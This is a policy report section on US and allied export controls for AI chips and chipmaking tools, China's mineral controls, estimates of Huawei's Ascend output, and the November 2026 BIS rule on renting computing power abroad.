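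A shortage of memory could considerably reduce the number of finished processors. CSIS said that Huawei had enough high-bandwidth memory for more than a year of production, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Acquired Over 2 Million AI Chip Dies Manufactured by TSMC* (2025). Huawei reportedly planned to double its output of the 910C to about 600,000 in 2026, which implies roughly 300,000 in 2025. A year's memory could therefore have been enough for as few as 300,000 processors, though the stock might have been much larger because "more than a year" sets no upper limit.

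On these figures, Huawei could have finished anywhere from 300,000 to 2 million processors with the TSMC dies. Most of the uncertainty comes from the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so a reliable count of HBM stacks would narrow the range more than a better estimate of TSMC's yield. At eight stacks per processor, Huawei would need about 13 million stacks to finish 1.6 million 910Cs, and processors built with dies from Chinese factories would draw on the same stock.

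TSMC could tell from its records how many wafers Sophgo had ordered, but not that the dies would end up with Huawei. An outside laboratory had to take apart a finished product to find that out. In October 2025, TechInsights again found TSMC dies, this time in several samples of the 910C, along with older HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix (Bloomberg Government, *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips*, 2025). Investigators can use such teardowns to establish where a part came from, but they can't tell from a few samples how many more there are.

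### Making foundries check their customers

The Bureau of Industry and Security issued its foundry due diligence rule in January 2025, a few months after the discovery. The rule was meant to fix the problem that a foundry may not know how powerful the chip it is making will be. According to *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), contracts may forbid the foundry to analyse a customer's design, performance is hard to judge from the design file, and another company may package several modest dies into one powerful processor.

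BIS had told foundries to be suspicious of products with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors. It later concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the performance limit. A foundry had no such warning sign for those chips and could end up relying on the customer's word.

The 2025 rule reversed the burden of proof. A foundry or packaging company must presume that certain advanced logic chips are controlled data centre chips. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025) lists three ways to overcome this presumption:

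- An approved or authorised designer attests that the chip falls below the performance limit.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and countries under a US arms embargo such as China, and verifies the number of transistors.
- A packaging company that BIS has approved does the verification.

A designer becomes approved by applying to BIS. Authorised status was a quicker route for designers with headquarters in Taiwan or certain countries friendly to the United States, if they had no parent company in Macau or an embargoed country. These designers had to give the foundry information about their transactions, which the foundry had to report to BIS. This makes the rule useful for monitoring as well as restriction, because BIS learns about orders from newer customers while the chips are still in production.

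The quicker route is temporary. In April 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved the deadline for designers to apply for approved status to 31 December 2026. After that date, a designer with a pending application can keep its authorised status for only 180 days.

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 removed the second and third ways of overcoming the presumption for designers located in, or with an ultimate parent in, China and other countries of concern. It did the same for designers from Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) advises foundries to screen their customers again by both location and ultimate parent.

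Under the November rule, a foundry or packager also needs a licence to send a data centre chip anywhere in the world if the chip's designer is neither approved nor authorised. This harms Israeli companies, apparently unintentionally. Israel is not one of the countries whose designers can be authorised, so Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) predicts immediate disruption for any Israeli designer of advanced chips that BIS has not already approved.

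These changes would make an order like Sophgo's much harder to place. Under the 2025 rule, TSMC could still have accepted a Chinese designer's chip as uncontrolled after packaging it and counting its transistors. Now either the designer would need BIS approval or TSMC would need a licence. But the rule still depends on knowing who owns the customer. A front company with an office in Taiwan and a well-hidden Chinese parent could get around it, although its orders would be reported.

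The rest of the November rule concerns buyers and renters of finished chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) treats foreign foundries as one of three ways Chinese companies had obtained advanced computing power, along with renting and diversion.

### The MATCH Act and the machines in Chinese factories

Foundry rules don't help when the foundry is in China, so the United States and its allies rely mainly on their control over chipmaking machines. According to one estimate in the Hindustan Times article, Chinese factories have 340 or more DUV machines, over twice as many as three years earlier. Chipmakers can use DUV machines to make advanced chips by exposing the same wafer several times, but the yield is only about 40%. Huawei's processors therefore need about twice as many wafers per working die as they would at the usual yield.

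In April 2026, members of Congress introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act (MATCH Act), which would restrict these machines further. It would bar sales of immersion DUV machines, the more capable kind, to anywhere in China. As introduced, it would also restrict a wider range of equipment and support for five Chinese companies, including Huawei and SMIC.

The bill would first direct the US government to negotiate matching controls with allies, mainly the Netherlands and Japan. According to Zhang (2026), in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools*, the deadline for these talks would be 150 days after enactment, with a possible 90-day extension.

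The United States has so far given the Netherlands and Japan time to catch up with its own controls, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*. The bill would end that wait by requiring the Commerce Department to widen the foreign direct product rule and apply US controls directly to the foreign machines if the two countries failed to catch up.

Servicing may matter more than new sales. A ban on new machines limits how fast Chinese chipmakers can expand, but the machines they already have keep running if someone supplies parts, software updates and repairs. American toolmakers can't service equipment in advanced Chinese factories, while ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron still can. Earlier versions of the bill would have effectively ended their work there. Eastland reported that the version lawmakers cleared in December instead requires the companies to get US permission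 to service restricted tools. The effect will depend on how readily the Commerce Department grants permission.

The MATCH Act had not become law as of early December 2026. Eastland, citing people familiar with the negotiations, wrote that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed one every year for the last half century, so the MATCH Act had a good chance of becoming law, but it still needed final votes and the president's signature.

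The allies could also lose information by ending service. Engineers who maintain a machine can see whether it is running and which parts are wearing out, and its manufacturer can use that to judge how busy the factory is. Nobody has shown that toolmakers systematically share such observations with their governments. But if Chinese technicians take over the work, toolmakers will no longer have these observations to share.

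### What the allies think of enforcing the rules

The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said in Beijing in November that his government was focused on making sure the MATCH Act did not pass. The Netherlands has itself restricted ASML's sales, first of EUV machines and then of the best DUV machines, so its objection is partly to who decides on restrictions and how far they go.

They also have a lot of money at stake. ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its sales in 2026, down from 29.1% in 2025. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, argues that the bill would speed up China's development of competing machines. Chinese engineers might also take the existing machines apart and copy them.

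John Moolenaar, a Republican sponsor of the bill, replies that China will use the machines to build its own industry and push ASML out of the market anyway. This is the dispute from the previous section about whether using a chokepoint destroys it. Dassen has a commercial interest in his answer, but that doesn't make it wrong. Some Dutch critics also complain of unfairness, since Washington had let Nvidia sell advanced chips in China in return for a quarter of the proceeds.

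Allied companies also have to worry about Chinese law. In 2026, China adopted decrees under which foreign firms can face heavy penalties for breaking contracts to comply with foreign sanctions. A toolmaker that stopped servicing a Chinese factory on American orders could be penalized in China.

Japan has a similar commercial problem, because Tokyo Electron gets an even larger share of its revenue from China than ASML does. Japan has also let its companies keep servicing equipment that they could no longer sell to the same factories, so the MATCH Act would require a change of policy.

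In South Korea and Taiwan, much of the burden falls on the companies that supply the chips. Samsung and SK Hynix say they stopped doing business with Huawei after the 2020 restrictions, but their memory was still found in Huawei's processors years later. The American controls on HBM introduced in December 2024 also restrict the two companies' sales. TSMC has to investigate its customers' corporate parents and report on some of their orders to a foreign government.

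A full count of AI chips would require more cooperation from South Korea and Taiwan. South Korean companies hold most of the world's records on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and TSMC holds the main records on wafers and packaging. American law can require reports on particular transactions, but the United States could get regular access to complete production figures much more easily if the South Korean and Taiwanese governments agreed.

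## How controls push both sides to replace each other's inputs

China buys chips and chipmaking tools from abroad, and American companies depend on China for minerals and magnets. Since late 2024, both governments have restricted exports that the other needs, and both want to replace the imports they might lose. China's progress with its own AI chips affects monitoring, because a chip made and sold entirely within China doesn't pass through a foreign foundry, licensing office or customs post.

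### China's controls on minerals

In December 2024, after the Biden administration restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking tools, China retaliated by banning exports to the United States of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials such as synthetic diamond. AI processors consist mainly of silicon, so the ban threatened the equipment used to make and run them more than the processors themselves. Gallium and germanium go into power electronics and the optical links between servers, and factories use diamond tools to cut and grind wafers.

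In April 2025, soon after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China began requiring licences for exports of seven rare-earth elements. Toolmakers use rare earths in the strong magnets that position wafers inside their machines. One of the seven, yttrium, protects the walls of the chambers where plasma etches the circuits.

On 9 October 2025, China added five more elements and claimed authority over some goods made abroad, much as the United States does with its foreign direct product rule. Mondaq's *PRC Announces New Export Controls On Rare Earth And Battery Materials* (2025) explains that certain foreign products would need a Chinese licence if listed Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value, or $100 of material in a $100,000 component. China also announced closer checks on exports related to advanced chips and to AI with potential military uses.

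China's share of supply varies widely by material. It has a near-monopoly on primary gallium, but US Geological Survey estimates quoted in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) put its share at about 80% for natural graphite and 36% for mined antimony. For rare-earth processing, Akimitsu calculates a Herfindahl-Hirschman score of 8,100, which is consistent with a Chinese share of about 90%.

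Other countries could rebuild much of this capacity. Akimitsu finds that refining is more concentrated than reserves for every mineral with reported reserves. Gallium has no deposits of its own, so refiners extract traces of it from aluminium ore. China's position therefore results more from industrial investment than from geology. In November 2026, Trump said the United States would have all the rare earths it needed in ten months. That seems optimistic, because the country would need refineries and magnet factories as well as new mines, and customers would still have to test the products.

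### What each side gave up in the truce

Trump and President Xi Jinping met in South Korea on 30 October 2025 and agreed to pause many of these measures for a year. According to a White House fact sheet summarised by Fortune (2025), China would suspend the October controls and end its investigations of American chip companies. It would also issue general licences to export rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite to American users.

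In return, the United States lowered its tariffs and suspended the Affiliates Rule from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026, according to DLA Piper's *US trade deal with China update* (2025). The rule, which had been in force for only six weeks, extended the restrictions on blacklisted companies to any firm they owned by 50% or more. The suspension was the most important American concession for AI chips, because exporters have less reason to investigate who owns a customer when the restrictions apply only to companies named on the list. EY (2025) reports that the United States also paused measures against Chinese shipping.

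According to NDTV Profit's *US Chip Curbs Force Xi To Weigh Response Before Trump Summit*, the two governments also had a tacit bargain that Washington would hold off on new technology restrictions while Chinese minerals kept flowing. American officials complained that rare-earth magnets were arriving more slowly than they expected.

The bargain came under greater strain in November 2026. On 9 November, China extended its pause on the newer rare-earth controls to 10 January 2027. On 16 November, the United States published its new rule on foundries, chip sales and remote access. China's Commerce Ministry replied the next day that it would take countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. Yet on 24 November, the ministry extended its suspension of the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony to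 27 January 2027.

As of late November, China had therefore not used its strongest mineral controls to retaliate against the chip rule. But it extended each suspension by only two months, so it can still threaten to restore the controls soon. It has also kept its general licensing requirements and its ban on exports for American military use, as the China specialist Bonnie Glaser told VOA (2026). The truce could still collapse over another issue, such as Washington's plan, announced on 25 November, for a 20% tariff on Chinese goods.

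### How many AI chips China makes

Huawei is China's largest producer of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that it will make about 1.5 million Ascend processors in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The estimate divides them by the memory they use:

| Processor | Estimated output, 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory than HBM, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
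| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Together they amount to 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of the compute that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship in the same year. Even at the extremes of Epoch's confidence intervals, Huawei's share reaches only 6%. Huawei's position relative to Nvidia may also worsen as output rises. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) cites a forecast that the production capacity of Chinese companies like Huawei will fall from 5.3% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2.2% in 2027.

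Huawei looks much stronger inside China. The market research firm IDC counted 572,000 Huawei accelerators shipped there in the first half of 2026, against 678,000 from Nvidia, whose shipments had fallen 44% in a year (Baptista and Pan, *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*). Alibaba's chip unit had 7% of the market, Cambricon 5%, Baidu's chip unit 4% and Hygon 3%. The five largest Chinese suppliers, including Huawei, together had 47%. However, IDC counted units, and a typical Nvidia chip does more work than one of Huawei's Ascend chips.

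Estimates of China's advanced chip production in 2025 differ by a factor of four. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Congress that China could make just 200,000 that year, according to The Wire China. Tom's Hardware quotes a range of 200,000 to 300,000, while Epoch AI estimates 800,000. The estimates probably differ partly because they count different chips, since the highest includes older Ascend models and processors built with TSMC dies. But IDC counted more than 300,000 Huawei accelerators shipped in the first half of 2025, so the low figures can't include everything Huawei sold.

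The 2026 estimate of 1.5 million units is also uncertain. Half of it, the 750,000 950PRs, comes from a reported Huawei plan. Huawei's forecast of $12 billion in AI chip revenue (Tom's Hardware, *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*, 2026) provides a weak check on the total. It implies an average of $8,000 per unit, far below the $20,000 that Epoch AI assumes for a 950DT. Either the other models are much cheaper or at least one of these numbers is wrong.

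### What limits Chinese production

Processor dies are probably not the main constraint. SemiAnalysis conservatively estimates that SMIC can process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Suppose Huawei gets 20,000 a month. With 82 large dies per wafer and the 40% yield mentioned earlier:

- 20,000 × 82 × 40% ≈ 656,000 working dies a month
- 656,000 ÷ 2 dies per processor × 12 months ≈ 3.9 million processors a year

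That is more than twice Huawei's estimated output. The new Ascend 950 also has smaller dies, so each wafer should supply more of them. But SMIC limits the quality of the chips. Without EUV machines, it can fit only about half as many transistors per unit of area as TSMC can. The 950DT performs about half as many 8-bit operations per second as the H100, which came out four years earlier.

Memory is a tighter limit. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks of HBM before the American controls of December 2024, and Epoch AI assumes that Huawei received 80% of them. Each 910C uses eight stacks, so Huawei's share was enough for about 1.3 million processors before manufacturing losses. The stockpile will probably run out in 2026. Production will then depend on Chinese HBM, smuggled HBM and designs that don't use HBM.

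CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is trying to fill the gap. Epoch AI uses a forecast that the wafers CXMT starts for HBM will rise from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. Even then, Huawei would make only about a million H100-equivalents a year from Chinese HBM, or roughly 1% of Nvidia's output. The calculation has two parts:

- In 2026, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM and gets 2.7 times as much compute from each gigabyte: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 200
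- In 2028, it has 11 times as much HBM and gets 9 times as much compute from each gigabyte: 11 × 9 ≈ 100

Even if most of the memory gap closed, Nvidia would still produce a hundred times as much compute as Huawei. Epoch AI estimates 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents for Huawei in an optimistic scenario for 2030, less than a fifth of its estimate for Nvidia in 2028.

The forecast may overestimate CXMT in the short run. According to *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026), no Chinese company was making HBM in volume as of late November 2026. CXMT's HBM3E, a recent generation, was in risk production, an early stage when a factory runs wafers before fully proving the process. The table's 240,000 processors with Chinese HBM would need nearly a million stacks. Huawei is shipping memory under its own name without saying who makes it, so outsiders can't easily check.

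China is replacing foreign chips partly by buying more foreign chipmaking equipment. Huawei plans to stack processor dies from 2030 to make up for SMIC's larger transistors, and it needs machines that bond the layers precisely. American export rules don't cover most of these machines. Besi, a Dutch company that makes them, earned about 27% of its revenue in China in the first half of 2025 and 45% by the fourth quarter.

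### Beijing's restrictions on Nvidia

Chinese companies buy fewer Nvidia chips because of Chinese policy as well as American controls. In November 2025, Reuters reported that Beijing had told new data centres with any state funding to use only domestic AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel their orders. Most Chinese data centres receive some state money, according to Trivium's *Doing Their Own Work Well*, so the instruction covered most of the market. Local governments also cut the electricity bills of some large data centres by up to half, because Chinese chips use more power for the same work.

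Because the guidance is not a published regulation, officials can make exceptions. Chinese companies also need approval to import the Nvidia chips that the US government allows to be exported.

IDC put Nvidia's share of the Chinese market at 34% in the first half of 2026, but didn't specify which Nvidia products it had counted or whether they included smuggled ones. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, however, has said that the share fell to zero. Many developers still prefer Nvidia. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips and went back to Nvidia after Huawei's engineers couldn't complete a training run. But by April 2026, DeepSeek had optimised its V4 model for Ascend.

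### What outsiders can no longer count

Decoupling should reduce both leverage and visibility. A government can't withhold an input that its rival no longer buys, and it loses the records of those sales. The estimates of Huawei's output illustrate this.

To estimate how many 910Cs Huawei could build, Epoch AI started from the foreign HBM that Chinese companies had stockpiled. For smuggled memory, it looked for unusual jumps in the published revenue of two foreign distributors. It calls that part highly speculative, but the illegal trade did leave some trace in foreign accounts. Epoch AI had no such records for processors with Chinese HBM, so that estimate depends on forecasts of CXMT's wafer production and on assumptions about yield and Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM, which it puts at 75%.

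Errors in the wafer count, the yield and Huawei's share multiply. If each figure could be 25% too high or too low, the true number of processors could be anywhere from about 100,000 to 470,000, compared with the estimate of 240,000. As Huawei uses up its foreign memory, more of its total output will have to be estimated this way.

Still, trade records were always incomplete, as the Sophgo order showed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that export controls don't themselves verify who uses a chip after its sale or detect its diversion through a third country. Outsiders therefore lose much of their ability to count chips when supply chains decouple, but they lose less knowledge of what the chips do, because they had little to begin with.

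Each country loses information when the other replaces its exports. A Chinese export licence can require an American buyer to disclose who will use a mineral and for what. If the United States refined its own gallium, China would lose that information along with its leverage.

There is a good argument that outsiders could still monitor Chinese chipmaking, because chip factories are large and few. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of AI treaty verification, argues that even a small chip factory would be easier to find than the hidden data centres inspectors would also have to look for. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes monitoring HBM production, processor fabrication, packaging and server assembly. It acknowledges China's emerging supply chain but still considers monitoring quite feasible.

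Finding a factory is much easier than counting the AI chips it makes, though. SMIC also makes phone processors, and satellite images can't show what share of its 60,000 monthly wafers goes to Huawei's AI chips. If analysts misjudge that share by ten percentage points, their estimate is off by 72,000 wafers a year. On the assumptions above, that is about 1.2 million AI processors, nearly as many as Huawei's whole estimated output.

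Counting HBM also works less well than it used to. The Ascend 950PR apparently uses none, so HBM records would miss half of the processors in the table, even if CXMT let monitors inspect its records. Monitors would have to count processor dies and packaging as well.

China will probably need foreign lithography machines until after 2030, and outsiders can use the manufacturers' sales records to estimate roughly how much capacity a factory could have. These records only set an upper limit on production. Outsiders will likely lose accurate counts of Chinese chips several years before they lose a rough idea of how many China could make. The United States and its allies could keep some leverage over tools throughout that period.

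### Selling chips or withholding them

Nvidia argues that the United States should allow it to sell chips to China. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, says export controls have forced the company to give up a $50 billion market to Huawei. If Chinese developers keep using Nvidia chips, they keep writing software for them, which makes switching harder. The revenue also pays for Nvidia's research instead of Huawei's. Another advantage of licensed sales is that they would leave a record.

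Epoch AI partly supports the concern about software, although it considers Huawei's disadvantage large. Chinese AI companies that have to use Ascend chips find faults in Huawei's software and help fix them. Nvidia's software improved in much the same way.

On the other side, McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, argues that the US should keep the controls because Huawei can't catch up with Nvidia. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates in *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) that the American rule permitting sales of Nvidia's H200 could allow exports of up to a million chips. An H200 performs about as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them would provide more compute than Huawei's entire estimated output in 2026. In the short run, selling gives China more compute and gives Washington limited leverage in return, because the chips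 would keep working for years if Washington later stopped sales.

The long-run case for withholding inputs is weaker. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* supports controls but concludes that they can at best slow and disrupt China's efforts. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* finds that export controls have historically done little to stop technology from spreading in the long run.

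Opponents of new controls often cite earlier ones as a warning. In 1998, Congress placed commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles, known as ITAR, after reports that American companies might have helped China improve its rockets. Foreign manufacturers then developed satellites without American parts and advertised them as "ITAR-free". Todd Tiahrt, a former congressman who voted for the law, argues in Townhall that it damaged the American industry and that Congress took nearly 15 years to correct it. American officials presumably lost information too, since a satellite without American parts needed no American licence.

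Tiahrt was writing against the MATCH Act and two other chip bills. His comparison between satellites and chips has limits. Foreign satellite makers could find substitutes for American parts, whereas China still can't buy or build an EUV machine. The satellite rules also burdened sales to friendly countries, while the chip controls mainly affect China. His example is most relevant to controls that give allied companies a reason to remove American parts from their products, as the MATCH Act might for ASML and Tokyo Electron.

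The two sides are also partly arguing about different goods. A government could sell finished chips while withholding the machines and memory needed to make them, as the United States has roughly done since it approved H200 sales in December 2025. Huawei's shipments nearly doubled over the year to mid-2026, whereas Nvidia's argument implies that the availability of its chips should have reduced Huawei's orders and slowed Chinese investment in HBM. This is not a fair test of the argument, however, because Beijing was restricting imports at the same time.

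Private Chinese data centres that are free to choose their chips would provide better evidence. If they keep buying Nvidia chips when they can, and keep writing software for them, then sales preserve some dependence. If they move to Huawei anyway, sales mostly add to China's compute. The case for withholding chips depends more on how fast CXMT can produce HBM. If it produces HBM much faster than the forecasts for 2027 and 2028, the controls will have delayed China less than their supporters expect.

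## Export licences and rules on renting computing power abroad

An export licence is a government's permission for a particular sale. Officials who review an application learn which chips the exporter wants to send, how many, and to whom, so licensing lets a government count chips as well as withhold them. For four years, American rules on AI chips mainly covered chips that Chinese companies wanted to own. Many Chinese companies instead rented the same chips in other countries, which lawyers generally thought was legal. The United States restricted these rentals as well in November 2026.

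### From the first chip rule to licensed H200 sales

The United States began requiring licences for the most powerful AI chips sold to China on 7 October 2022. The first rule covered only chips that were both very fast and able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its best chips that exchanged data more slowly. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the data-exchange test, so a chip's processing speed alone could bring it under control. The main threshold became a total processing performance of 4,800, less than a third of the H100's. The 2023 rule also covered companies headquartered in China wherever they operated, so they couldn't avoid it by having chips delivered to a subsidiary in Singapore.

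The Biden administration issued its broadest rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, in its last days in January 2025. The rule would have required licences for advanced AI chips worldwide, with exceptions for close allies and small orders. It also controlled the weights, or parameters, of some advanced models that developers keep private. After protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

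A replacement took 18 months, and companies were meanwhile unsure which older requirements still applied. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not confirm until 31 May 2026 that exporters needed a licence to supply the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

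The administration relaxed the rules on chip sales to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for chips below 21,000 TPP and 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth. Nvidia's H200 (15,832 TPP) and AMD's MI325X (20,919) are below the TPP limit, while Nvidia's newer B200 (36,000) exceeds it.

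The Bureau of Industry and Security attaches conditions to licences for these chips. An exporter can send China and Macau at most half as many of a given chip as it ships to customers in the United States, and the Chinese buyer has to screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

From December 2025 to May 2026, the US government approved roughly 880,000 chips for Chinese buyers. If they were all H200s, they would provide about as much compute as all the chips Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. But approved chips may not be delivered. Beijing was restricting imports, and Eastland reports that in November Nvidia told investors it had stopped selling licensed H200s. Licensing records therefore give an upper limit on legal sales but are weak evidence of how many chips Chinese companies have running.

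### How renting got around the rules

BIS had long treated cloud computing as outside its rules. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, traces this position to a January 2009 advisory opinion, which the agency reaffirmed in 2014. BIS reasoned that a company renting out computing power doesn't send the customer any hardware, software or technology, so it isn't exporting anything.

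As the controls on sales tightened, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips. National Law Review attributes this mainly to data centres built to serve customers in China, although some of the chips were probably smuggled into China. In Malaysia, a Chinese developer could use Nvidia's newest chips and others that were better than those it could legally buy at home.

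### What the November 2026 rule requires

The interim final rule took effect on 19 November 2026, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and may revise it. BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes this unusual credit as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue the rule.

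The main provision requires a licence to send advanced AI chips or servers to a data centre anywhere outside the United States if the sender knows that the data centre gives, or will give, certain companies access to more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power. These are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in any of about two dozen countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran. A sender also counts as knowing if it is aware of a high probability that the data centre gives or will give such access. BIS reviews applications case by case.

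The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States because their chips have not been exported. A Chinese company could therefore rent chips in Virginia without triggering it. This gap matters less for monitoring than for restricting access, because US authorities can demand records from an operator in Virginia much more easily than from one in Malaysia.

The control still applies to a chip after its sale. Suppose a Thai data centre bought 5,000 H100s for local customers in 2025 and signs a contract in 2027 to rent them all to a Chinese AI company. The chips stay where they are, but BIS treats the change of use as a transfer within Thailand, so the operator needs a licence even if it had no part in the original export. The control also covers chips installed in foreign-made servers.

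The rule also covers companies from outside China that train models for a Chinese company, take part in training them, or provide models to one, according to Holland & Knight. Read literally, it might apply to a European developer that sells a Chinese company access to a finished model running on rented chips. The chip supplier would find that hard to discover because it isn't a party to the sale.

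Chip sellers have to check how a data centre screens its customers, including whether anyone in China or another listed country owns or controls those customers, directly or indirectly. If the data centre won't or can't provide this information, BIS presumes that the seller knows about a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. An operator that wants new chips therefore has a strong commercial reason to provide it.

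Data centres that already provided a significant amount of compute to the listed companies have a 90-day transition period, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that don't get one "face future export restrictions". A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that the rule doesn't define how much compute is significant, though 12,000,000 TPP is the natural reading. WilmerHale adds that the rule doesn't identify which prohibition an operator would break by continuing to provide compute without a licence. The threatened restrictions matter mainly to operators that plan to buy more chips.

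Computing power used only for commercial recommender systems is exempt. These systems rank or suggest products, services or content, for example in online shops or on social media. A system that generates text, images, audio, video or software doesn't qualify. The exporter has to report the arrangement to BIS, including the customer and the amount of compute. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the rule's introduction gives operators serving recommender systems 90 days before they need a licence, but the rule itself exempts them indefinitely.

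### The five added countries

A second provision requires a licence for shipments of advanced AI chips to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever the chips are for. BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal in these countries. When reviewing an application, it takes into account how effective the country's export controls are and how well the country cooperates with American enforcement.

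No licence is needed if the final recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. An American cloud company can therefore keep expanding in Malaysia while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for every shipment. The main provision still applies to both, so the American company can't rent large amounts of compute to Chinese customers without a licence.

Exporters that use the exception must file monthly reports that give the companies involved and their ultimate parents, the destination, any additional end users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date (National Law Review, 2026). These reports and the licence applications should give BIS a fairly complete account of new legal shipments to the five countries. They won't cover chips that arrived before the rule, which may be most of the chips in those countries for some time.

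### How much compute the threshold allows

By National Law Review's figures, 12,000,000 TPP is about 758 H100s, 334 B200s, or five of the racks in which Nvidia sells 72 B200s together. The worked example from the start of the report gives a rough idea of what a customer could do with that much hardware, assuming again that it gets 40% of the chips' maximum speed:

- 12,000,000 TPP ÷ 15,832 TPP per H100 ≈ 758 chips
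- 758 chips × 10^15 FLOP/s × 0.4 ≈ 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s
- 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s × 31.5 million seconds in a year ≈ 10^25 FLOP

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. A customer just below the American threshold would need about a year to do that much training, ten years to reach 10^26 FLOP, and more than fifty to match Grok 4's training run. The American threshold is therefore far below the computing power a developer needs to train a leading model in a reasonable time.

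The new threshold is strict by the standards of earlier rules. Chips that reach it would have cost about $26 million at the H100's release price, and they need roughly 1 MW of power, including cooling. In guidance from May 2025, BIS told exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 MW. The diffusion rule would have let each customer buy chips totalling 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, more than twice the new threshold.

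The threshold applies to computing power, not total use, so a customer can stay below it by training slowly. Renting 750 H100s for a year provides about as much compute as renting 7,500 for five weeks, but only the larger rental requires a licence.

The rule adds up capacity across "linked data centres", which share resources and workloads as a single whole, even if their only connection is digital. An operator therefore can't stay below the threshold by dividing one Chinese customer's cluster between two buildings on the same network.

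But the rule doesn't add up everything a customer rents from unconnected providers. Suppose a Chinese developer rents 750 H100s from each of 20 such data centres. It would have 15,000 chips without triggering a licence requirement, enough for 10^26 FLOP in about 190 days at 40% use. Using them all for one training run would be difficult, because slow connections between sites leave chips waiting for data. It might also turn the sites into linked data centres, though the operators might never find out. Splitting is much more practical for smaller experiments and answering users' questions, which don't need fast connections between sites.

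Operators also need to know whether the threshold applies to each Chinese customer separately or to all of them combined. Katten advises operators to track each customer group against the threshold, while WilmerHale describes counting the access that covered companies receive at the site. Ten unrelated Chinese start-ups with 100 H100s each would be over the threshold if counted together and well under it if counted separately.

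### What a cloud provider can see

To bill its customers, a cloud provider collects each one's name, company documents and source of payment, and it records how many chips they rented and for how many hours. It can usually also measure how much power the chips drew and how much data went in and out.

These records are enough to set an upper limit on a customer's training compute. A customer who rents 2,000 H100s for 60 days can perform at most about 10^25 operations at 16 bits, or about 4 × 10^24 at 40% use. The provider can calculate this limit from the invoice without looking at the customer's data. But if the customer also rents elsewhere, each provider sees only its own share of the total. A government could calculate the total only if all the providers reported their shares.

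The November rule requires a chip seller to collect information about the data centre's customer checks and be able to give it to BIS. It doesn't require this kind of regular reporting, so most of the information will stay in company files until investigators ask for it. BIS will learn more from the monthly reports on the five countries, but those cover chip shipments and don't record who rents the chips later.

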